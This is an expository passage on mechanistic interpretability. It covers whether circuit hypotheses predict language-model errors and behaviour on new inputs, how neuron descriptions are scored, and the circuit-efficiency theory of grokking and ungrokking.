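Finally, researchers can build *inputs that should make the mechanism fail*. Lee and colleagues suggest analysing a model on ordinary inputs and using the findings to write a challenge set. For the string-closing circuit, the set might contain double-quoted strings with many apostrophes. Predictions of failure are often the riskiest in Popper's sense, because there may be little reason to expect an error without the hypothesis.

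Success on one kind of new input doesn't guarantee success on another. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against confusing two tests of autoencoder features. A feature may correctly stay inactive on artificial inputs unlike anything in its training data, yet respond to only part of a real category missing from that data.

### Forecasting and monitoring

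Researchers use the phrase "predicting behaviour from a network's internals" for two different tasks. In *forecasting*, they examine the internals only on familiar inputs and then predict what the network will do on new ones. In *monitoring*, they read the network's activations while it processes the new input and predict something about the output, such as whether it is correct.

Li and colleagues' experiments are examples of forecasting. In the models that form questions, they looked for an attention head that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just before the question begins, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Models with such a head mostly applied the main-clause rule to the unfamiliar sentences.

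The baseline here is a prediction based on how each model was built and trained. In the bracket experiment, the number of layers was already informative, because no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues report that predictions using attention patterns were better than predictions from such settings alone.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used mechanistic hypotheses to monitor whether a model's answers are right. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judges whether an item's price falls between two bounds. Earlier work had identified activations that carry the result of this comparison. In a method they call *counterfactual simulation*, Huang, Tao and colleagues copy these activations from the model's processing of a question in a new format into its processing of many familiar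 questions that it had answered correctly. If the model uses the same mechanism on the new question, the copied activations should change its answers to the familiar questions in the way the hypothesis implies. The score is the share of cases in which they do, and a high score predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

The natural baseline is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The table shows five of the ten tests, with the best version of each method. The last two columns give the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

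| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy before and after | AUC from confidence | AUC from counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with two names | Language of the names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Added distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
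| Following an instruction | Greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was largest where the mechanism was well understood and small for multiple-choice exams, whose questions have little in common except their format. Confidence was much more competitive on familiar inputs, so a comparison using only familiar inputs would have missed most of the benefit of knowing the mechanism.

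These figures don't show how often a warning would be right in ordinary use, because each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some activations with strong causal effects predicted correctness poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues think these activations reflect early steps that the model computes easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Forecasting is a harder test of a hypothesis than monitoring, because it requires the mechanism to work the same way on inputs the researcher has not examined. A wrong forecast may mean that the hypothesis was wrong about familiar inputs, or that the network uses a different mechanism on new ones. Monitoring can help distinguish these explanations, but it gives no warning before the network processes an input.

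### How much one result is worth

Suppose a researcher uses a hypothesis to predict a network's output on 40 independent inputs and expects 90% of the predictions to be right. In the test, 36 are right. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on how many of the predictions we would expect to be right if a rival hypothesis were true.

If a baseline account implies only 60% agreement, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the baseline, is

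(0.9/0.6)³⁶ × (0.1/0.4)⁴ ≈ 8,500.

Someone who had thought the baseline a hundred times as probable as the hypothesis should now think the hypothesis 85 times as probable as the baseline. But if the baseline implies 88% agreement, the ratio is

(0.9/0.88)³⁶ × (0.1/0.12)⁴ ≈ 1.1,

and the same 36 successes provide almost no evidence. For this reason, an accuracy of 90% means little until we know what the baseline would have scored.

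The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the 90% figure before the test. That figure fits 36 out of 40 better than any other, so choosing it afterwards would mean fitting the hypothesis to the result.

A researcher can also estimate in advance how many inputs a test will need. If the hypothesis is true, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes about 13 inputs on average against the 60% baseline and about 1,500 against the 88% baseline. Looking for inputs on which the accounts disagree more often is usually less work than running that many. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proposes using a small pilot study to estimate the resources needed to test a claim about a mechanism. Researchers could then register the claim together with its testing budget, as they do for clinical trials. Some claims will still need too much testing to settle. The share of claims left unsettled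 shrinks only with the square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times the budget.

If the inputs are not independent, the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests. Suppose the 40 inputs come from ten templates with four different names in each, and the network always treats the four versions of a template alike. There are then only ten independent results, nine of them successes, and the likelihood ratio against the 60% baseline is

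(0.9/0.6)⁹ × (0.1/0.4) ≈ 9.6,

instead of 8,500. In practice, the versions will usually be only partly alike, and the right figure will be somewhere in between. A cautious researcher can count each template as one observation. In that case, writing new templates does much more to strengthen a test than adding names to old ones.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, combines many of these steps in a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The example is a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple recurrent design. After each symbol x, the network updates its state h by the rule

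hₜ₊₁ = tanh(W hₜ + u(xₜ)),

where W is a matrix of weights and u(x) is a list of numbers for each symbol. The proposed mechanism consists of "input-invariant dimensions", which, as the name suggests, are parts of the state that behave in the same way whichever symbol comes next.

Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* helps explain why this might matter. It proves that a certain guarantee of correct answers on inputs of any length exists only if the network has a safe region of states that no further symbol can take it out of. This condition suits tasks such as detecting whether a pattern has appeared, where the answer stays "yes" once it becomes "yes", but rules out the guarantee for tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Training aimed at producing such regions succeeded in all 350 runs on suitable tasks and in at most 7% of runs on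 the others.

In the *predict* stage of the pipeline, a researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on models that were not used to form the hypothesis. Bugaud tested 300 new models and obtained an AUC of 0.97. At the cut-off Bugaud had registered, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the positive cases.

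The *intervene* stage changes the proposed mechanism directly and controls for other effects of the change. When Bugaud altered the weights that supported the mechanism, the behaviour broke in all 393 cases. The *validate* stage tests whether the claim, and not just the model, holds in new conditions without retuning. The claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds and rejected 13. If each threshold had let through 5% of worthless hypotheses, two or more of 15 worthless ones would have passed about 17% of the time, so two survivors alone would be weak evidence. The results on 300 fresh models and the interventions are much stronger evidence because luck could hardly explain them.

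The pipeline is designed to test claims about populations of models, which is easiest when the models are small enough to train by the hundred. No one can train 300 new copies of a leading language model. A researcher with only one such model can still register predictions about new inputs and interventions, though the results will be weaker evidence about whether other models work the same way.

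### Scoring descriptions of neurons

The largest tests of prediction have used a much simpler kind of hypothesis, a short description of what activates a neuron or an autoencoder feature. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, from passages that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a set of test passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

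Most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these might do very badly on out-of-distribution text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to list words that fit each description and put them into new sentences. They also searched ordinary text for whatever else activated each neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. The descriptions still did much better than ones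 paired with neurons at random, which had almost no success.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were computed from ten passages per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random passages hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake will probably not affect the score. *Open source automated interpretability* gives a similar example, a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad but can still score well.

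Later methods ask a language model simpler questions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) defines *detection* as deciding whether anything in a passage activates the feature, and *fuzzing* as deciding whether particular marked tokens do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports typical scores of about 0.75 on both, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

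The choice of test passages matters a great deal. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, uses fourteen passages per feature, but ten are random, and random passages seldom contain near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. One language model writes descriptions from one set of articles, and a different model tests them on another set. Some test passages activate a similar feature but not the one being described, so an overly broad description should fail on them.

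Many features may have no good short description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen features from a model with 27 billion parameters. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Another 23 (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description.

A high score on a fuzzing test may not depend on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of features. The program that built these tests marked only strongly active tokens in the passages that activated a feature. In the other passages, it marked random tokens, but chose how many by counting both strongly and weakly active tokens. As a result, the active passages had 1.9 marks on average and the inactive ones had 3.6.

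A rule that only counts the marks, given how many the inactive passages have, achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. In a test that Chen registered in advance, on 500 further features, a rule without the information about inactive passages still scored 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models. A small set of results from a newer model, Gemma, was inconclusive.

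Chen found another shortcut in the way Neuronpedia cuts out its passages. Most have 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of those that activate a feature, the highest activation is on the middle token. Guessing 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

The language models didn't necessarily use the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of the one original language model that Chen retested barely changed. Chen also didn't show that any published ranking of features or autoencoders was wrong. But the shortcut makes the scores harder to interpret, because 83.8% is impressive compared with random guessing and much less so compared with a rule that counts marks.

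Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description and the advantage disappears when another feature's description is used instead. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random points and giving active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks. On passages cut this way, a commercial model's guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when given the right description and at 0.013 when given a wrong one. The descriptions therefore contained real information, though the correlation was far from perfect.

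### What a component does

Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active would not establish its function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences.

Hu and colleagues want researchers who infer a component's role to state the operation it supposedly performs and to design interventions whose effects rival accounts predict differently. The hypothesis should imply where and when an intervention's effect will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. If the full-stop neuron signals that a capital comes next, activating it mid-sentence should make a capital more likely at the next word without affecting the model's count of sentences. If the neuron keeps count, the effect should appear when the model outputs the number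 of sentences so far, and capitals should be unaffected.

Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches as a warning. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The brief silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so its immediate effect doesn't isolate what that region does. Ablating part of a neural network can mislead researchers in a similar way, so they need to predict what should stay the same as well as what should change.

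Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as their descriptions imply. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they used prompts of the form "The year after Y is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles implied by their descriptions. The model may still have the concept of a year but spread the information over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

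## Has knowledge of mechanisms predicted errors that nobody had seen?

Two research teams have used a language model's mechanism to predict what would make the model fail, and it did. A third team used mechanisms to tell which of a model's answers to unfamiliar questions were wrong. To judge how much knowing the mechanisms helped, we need to know what someone could have predicted from the model's outputs alone.

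### Losing count of a line

Emails, computer code and court rulings often come in lines of limited width, and a language model trained on such text learns to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. This is difficult because the model receives the text as a list of tokens, without the number of characters in each. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, does it.

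The main example is a text in lines of up to 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the sentence should end with "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, because it takes ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model gets there in four steps:

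1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line has so far, starting from the last line break.
2. At each line break, a partly different set of heads measures the distance from the previous break, which gives the width of the lines.
3. Further heads compare the count with the width to estimate how much room is left.
4. Later layers compare the room left with the length of the likeliest next word.

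The first step depends heavily on attention to line breaks. One head attends to the last break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. It pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters while it attends to the break, and towards 40 afterwards. Other heads switch at other distances, and together they produce a fairly accurate count. An intervention supports this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represents the count with its average value for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

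If these heads attended to something other than a line break, the model should misjudge the length of a line. To find a candidate, Gurnee and colleagues examined the heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. Diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, and code can follow it on the same line, so it may be useful for the model to start counting there, although "@@" has no such function in ordinary prose.

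Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the lines. As predicted, the heads attended partly to the "@@". The insertion also disrupted the model's line-break prediction. They compare this to a visual illusion, like the drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

Any odd characters might have had this effect, so they also tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those looked like code or delimiters, such as "@@" and ">>". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

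In another test, the model had to state which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one line changed its answer, whichever order the options came in. But when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line. We would expect this pattern if the model measured the marked line from the "@@" onwards, and it is much more specific than what general confusion would produce.

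Someone who saw only the outputs might have guessed that strange characters would make a line break slightly less likely, as most of the sequences did, but would have had little reason to single out "@@". If, say, nine of the 180 sequences disrupt the prediction substantially, a random choice would find one only 5% of the time. However, running the model on all 180 is quick and requires no access to its internals. A search using only outputs could therefore have found the same errors, though knowing the mechanism shortened the search and explained the errors.

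The 180 sequences are probably better evidence for the mechanism than the original success. Gurnee and colleagues had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in diffs, so testing it in prose extended a known pattern to a new setting. It would be surprising for distraction and disruption to go together across so many other sequences if the heads' attention had nothing to do with the errors.

It is unknown whether other models make the same mistake. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar counting in open-weight models. Gemma-2-9B correctly predicted 77.9% of line breaks, while no version of GPT-2 predicted more than 19.7%. Probes recovered the position in the line well from most of the better models, though from later layers than in Haiku. The paper reports no attempt to reproduce the illusion, which would be easy to test on these models.

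### Averaging brackets

Besides closing strings, the sparse models of Gao and colleagues had to close Python lists with the right number of brackets, one or two. A simple list such as `[3, 5, 8]` ends with one, but a list at the end of another list needs two.

A reliable method would add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found is cruder. It first marks each opening bracket. An attention head then attends equally to every token so far, so its output is proportional to the average

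b / n,

where b is the number of opening brackets and n is the number of tokens. A second head acts as a threshold and favours two closing brackets only if this average is high enough.

The circuit works on typical lists because nested lists have more opening brackets. But the average also depends on the number of tokens, and it includes brackets unrelated to the list. The table shows the consequences, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.075.

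| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | Two | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | One | Two |

Gao and colleagues tested for both predicted errors in the whole model, not just the isolated circuit. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a simple list with two brackets, which they present as a demonstration, without an error rate. For the other error, they tried nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the probability of the right answer fell until the model preferred the wrong one, and the activation that carries the average shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n.

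A person who hadn't seen the circuit might well have guessed that a small model would make errors on long lists or stray brackets, since models often do worse on longer inputs. But if the model had simply lost the information it needed, its output would have drifted towards even odds between the two answers. Instead, it came to give the wrong answer the higher probability. The circuit also implies that length should cause errors on nested lists but not on simple ones, because a longer simple list only moves the average further below the threshold. A general expectation that long lists are hard doesn't imply this difference. Gao and colleagues report long-list results only for nested lists, so their results don't test this part of the prediction.

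It is less clear how far the prediction carries over to ordinary dense models, in which most weights are not zero. Gao and colleagues first reported these errors in November 2025, and only for the sparse model. A later version of the paper adds that the attack with long lists also works on "similarly capable dense models", which they take as evidence that the error is not specific to sparse training. They do not report how many dense models they tried, how long the lists had to be or how often the models failed.

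Even if dense models fail on most long lists, averaging may not be the cause. For example, a dense model might attend mainly to recent tokens and so miss an opening bracket far back in the text. A researcher could test between the two explanations by adding unrelated text before a short nested list. The extra text would lower an average over all tokens, so a model that averages should output one bracket. A model that misses distant brackets should be unaffected, because the list's own brackets are as close as before. Testing the dense models with stray brackets in comments would also help.

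*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the comparison. Researchers tried to explain on which inputs a single weight matters, then checked each explanation by ablating the weight, which should reduce performance only on those inputs. Many weights in sparse models had explanations that passed, but not many in dense models did. A dense model may still average its brackets, but it probably spreads the calculation over many more weights.

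### Telling wrong answers from right ones

Counterfactual simulation, a method from Huang, Tao and colleagues, uses mechanisms differently, by copying activations from an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. For example, if the model answers "yes" when asked whether a price in a new currency format falls between two bounds, the copied activations should make it answer "yes" to the familiar questions too. The more often they do, the more likely the original answer is to be right.

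This requires the model's answer to the new question and an additional run for each familiar question. Huang and colleagues also propose *value probing*, which takes less computation. They train a simple classifier on the same activations to recognise the possible values of the variable, such as "within the bounds" and "outside the bounds". The score for a new question is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If it assigns 0.98 to "within the bounds", the model has probably computed the variable normally. If it assigns 0.55, the activations lie near the border between the two values, so the answer is more doubtful.

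Value probing misses errors in which the model clearly represents the wrong value, because the classifier will be just as confident as if the value were right. This may be one reason value probing did much worse than counterfactual simulation on several tests.

One of the five tasks was to follow an instruction about when to refuse questions on Harry Potter. For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the inputs in two ways that should not affect the right answer. For comparison, they used the model's confidence, which represents methods that use only outputs. They also trained ordinary probes to distinguish right from wrong answers using the activations at the last token of the prompt, without considering the mechanism. The table gives the AUC for one of the changes to each task. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

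| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names, in reworded sentences | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| Facts, in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Exams, with different symbols for the options | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Refusals, with reworded prompts | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

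Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.86 over all ten tests, while the best single version of confidence averaged 0.72. The gap is partly due to how unreliable each alternative was. Picking the best method without a mechanism for each test, which nobody could have done in advance, raises the alternatives' average to about 0.80. Value probing beat the best confidence score in only five of the ten tests, once by 0.004.

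The price task gives the clearest evidence that knowing the mechanism helped. On familiar questions, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation fell to 0.856. A probe for correctness trained on the activations that carry the comparison also fell, to 0.693, so reading the right activations was not enough. Counterfactual simulation probably fell less because it tests whether those activations still have their usual effect on the output.

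The AUC of 0.997 for names in another language is less impressive than it looks. The relevant variable is whether the right name comes first or second, and Huang and colleagues allow its expected value to come from either the model's answer or the question. Anyone who takes it from the question already knows the right name and could find the errors by comparing that name with the model's answer. Most people can also tell without help whether a price lies between two bounds. The methods would be most useful for questions whose answers are hard to check, such as the facts and exams, but on the exams they had little or no advantage.

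Both methods monitor the model as it processes the new question, so neither forecasts an error from the question alone, though value probing can give a warning before the model answers. The researchers also didn't learn from the mechanism which changes would cause errors. They had to run the model to find changes that noticeably lowered its accuracy. With the bracket circuit, by contrast, a researcher can work out that a long list may cause an error before the model has processed one.

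Still, Huang and colleagues did make a more general novel prediction, that answers produced by the usual mechanism would be right more often than other answers, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Neither of their methods needs examples of wrong answers, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn from them. They located the mechanism using familiar questions that the model answered correctly, and it then helped to identify errors on questions in new formats. This is evidence that the mechanism matters for accuracy, but it is much less direct than a correct prediction of a particular error would be.

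### Failed predictions and missed errors

We can't tell from published successes how often this kind of reasoning works. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three of their 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. For one of the three, they report errors that they derived from the circuit. Gurnee and colleagues give results for 180 inserted sequences but don't say whether they tried to construct other illusions and failed. A researcher who predicts an error from a circuit and finds that the model gets the answer right has little to publish, and may conclude that the circuit needs more work.

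Some researchers use a mechanism to predict errors but don't test the predictions. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes a model that looks for security flaws in code. The model seems to recognise signs of safe code and to classify code as vulnerable when those signs are missing. If so, an attacker could hide a flaw by adding harmless code that looks safe, and the model should wrongly flag safe code written in an unfamiliar style. Both predictions are specific enough to test, but the paper presents the first as something attackers "could theoretically" do and the second as a possible failure.

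A circuit can also predict errors that the model doesn't make. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori applied Gao and colleagues' method to sentences in which a model chooses between "him" and "her" to refer to the first of two people. In the sentences used to find the circuits, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore pick the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

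Drori repeated the search from 100 different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits did well enough to keep. Many followed the second rule, which fails whenever both people have the same gender. The whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so anyone who trusted these circuits would have predicted errors that the model mostly doesn't make. The bracket predictions avoid this problem because Gao and colleagues tested them on the whole model. Drori would like to see a search for similar failures among attribution graphs, the diagrams of interacting features with which Gurnee and colleagues began their analysis.

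*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence about errors. It measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the whole model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. One test used the well-known circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small and three circuits that automated methods found for the same task. With mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The well-known circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Because there are only two possible answers, it chose the right name in the other 84.8% of cases where the model was wrong.

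Circuits tend to reproduce a model's errors less well than its right answers, and the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain this. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close calls, which any approximation can easily change. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close right answers, the gap shrank in several of the multiple-choice tests but remained for every circuit in the task with names. There were exceptions, including a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, which reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers.

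Many of the errors that the circuit failed to reproduce came from parts of the model it left out. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to the circuit, allowing each to act only at certain positions in the sentence. They chose 63 of 3,574 candidates. With these additions, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on 26,000 new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen components worked less well.

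The fall of 0.41 points matters because the model made only 225 errors on these sentences. The larger circuit reproduced about 137 more of those errors, but it also disagreed with the model on about 106 more of the right answers. If it were used to forecast which sentences the model will get wrong, it would therefore raise many more false alarms than one would expect from the 75.1%. The researchers had also used known errors to choose the additions to the circuit, so the fresh sentences tested only whether it could predict more errors of a familiar kind, not a kind that nobody had seen.

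## Can a mechanism predict what happens under untried training conditions?

Most networks improve on new examples at about the same time as they improve on their training examples. In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues reported small networks in which these improvements came thousands of training steps apart. A network would get every training example right while failing on almost all new ones, then start getting the new ones right long after it seemed to have nothing left to learn. They called this *grokking*.

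A standard task for studying grokking is addition modulo 113, adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which the network got all its training pairs right by step 200, but its error on the other pairs only began to fall around step 3,500.

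Their explanation is about how mechanisms compete during training, so it can be used to predict what would happen under untried training conditions and in networks that did not yet exist.

### Two circuits in one network

According to Varma and colleagues, the network contains a memorising circuit, which stores the answers to the training pairs, and a generalising circuit, which computes the answer and so works on any pair. Researchers had already found that the generalising circuit for this task treats numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometry.

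Training minimises a quantity of the form

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × P²,

where P, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The second term is *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still reduce the prediction error by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm.

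If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. This shift comes late because the generalising circuit takes longer to develop. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where each circuit was a lookup table with an adjustable strength. The simulation reproduced grokking. Performance on new examples never improved when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it improved immediately when both tables could grow equally fast.

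### The critical dataset size

Why should the generalising circuit be more efficient? The argument considers what happens when the training set grows by one example.

1. On average, the larger set should not lead to a more efficient network. If it did, that network would also have had a lower loss on the smaller set, so training there should already have favoured it.
2. The generalising circuit already gets the new example right. It doesn't have to change, so its efficiency stays the same however many examples there are.
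3. The memorising circuit almost always gets the new example wrong. It has to store another answer, which takes more parameter norm for the same logits, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows.
4. A handful of examples is very easy to memorise. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that memorising is more efficient on tiny datasets.
5. If the task has enough possible examples, there must be a size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. This is the *critical dataset size*.

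To use invented numbers, suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain logit, and the memorising circuit needs 10 + D/50, where D is the number of examples. The memorising circuit then needs 20 at 500 examples, 30 at 1,000 and 50 at 2,000, so the critical size is 1,000, where the two circuits need the same norm. The strength of weight decay isn't part of this comparison, so changing it should not move the critical size.

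### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this argument:

- The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, and the generalising circuit does not.
- A network that has grokked will lose its ability to generalise if it trains further on a small enough part of its data, with a sharp transition near the critical size. They call this *ungrokking*.
- The accuracy that remains after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
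- Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of both circuits and show a late rise to middling accuracy, or *semi-grokking*.

To test the first, they needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They got memorising networks by training on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. To get generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric circuit. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones, though it varied a lot between runs.

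To test for ungrokking, they trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on a subset. When the subset was small, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect. The accuracy curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also appeared on many of nine other tasks, and in most of them the transition did not depend on weight decay.

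Semi-grokking was much harder to find. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended in clear semi-grokking. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results. The network already had almost no error on the smaller dataset, so there was little obvious reason for it to change. Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, but here the researchers only removed examples. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma pointed out that ungrokking also counts against rival explanations. If networks grok because they finally find a good internal representation of the numbers, they should keep it when the dataset shrinks. The idea that networks wander at random until they find the general solution also doesn't explain why they would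 leave it.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory also allowed the network to settle on one circuit or the other, so the theory would have survived if no run had shown semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues explain the long plateaus by supposing that training finds a series of increasingly efficient generalising circuits. They proposed this explanation after seeing the plateaus, so for now it only accommodates them.

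The theory also doesn't give a value for the critical size, as Varma confirmed to AXRP. The experiments suggest that it has no single value. Networks reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs when trained from scratch, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they had already grokked. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because a network's starting point affects which circuits it learns.

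### What the predictions leave open

None of the predictions depends on how either circuit works inside, as the simulation showed by reproducing grokking with two lookup tables. Ungrokking should still occur if the network added numbers by a non-trigonometric method that was just as efficient and slow to develop, so evidence for the trigonometric circuit has to come from elsewhere.

Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the memorising circuit's algorithm, and they measure its contribution as whatever remains after they subtract the trigonometric part of the logits. Their theory also treats the circuits as separate until their logits are added. Varma told the AXRP podcast that this is "completely unrealistic", because the circuits share many weights, but that the simplified model still predicts well. Ungrokking therefore supports a claim about the relative efficiency of two kinds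 of solution, but provides little information about which parts of the network implement them.

### Later work on grokking

The hypothesis's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found no grokking in a typical run without weight decay, but other researchers had seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that training has some other built-in bias toward efficient circuits. In the AXRP interview, Varma agreed that the theory then also predicts that networks that grok without weight decay will ungrok on small enough datasets.

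*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that, without weight decay, networks that had grokked stopped generalising after about ten million steps of training on their original dataset. The efficiency hypothesis doesn't predict this, since the dataset hadn't shrunk, but it doesn't strictly rule it out either, because it assumes weight decay.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. Singh and colleagues trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The imitators generalised from 20% of the possible pairs, which Singh and colleagues consider below the critical dataset size. They did so even without weight decay and while their weight norms were rising. Networks trained on the same amount of data without another network to imitate failed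 to generalise.
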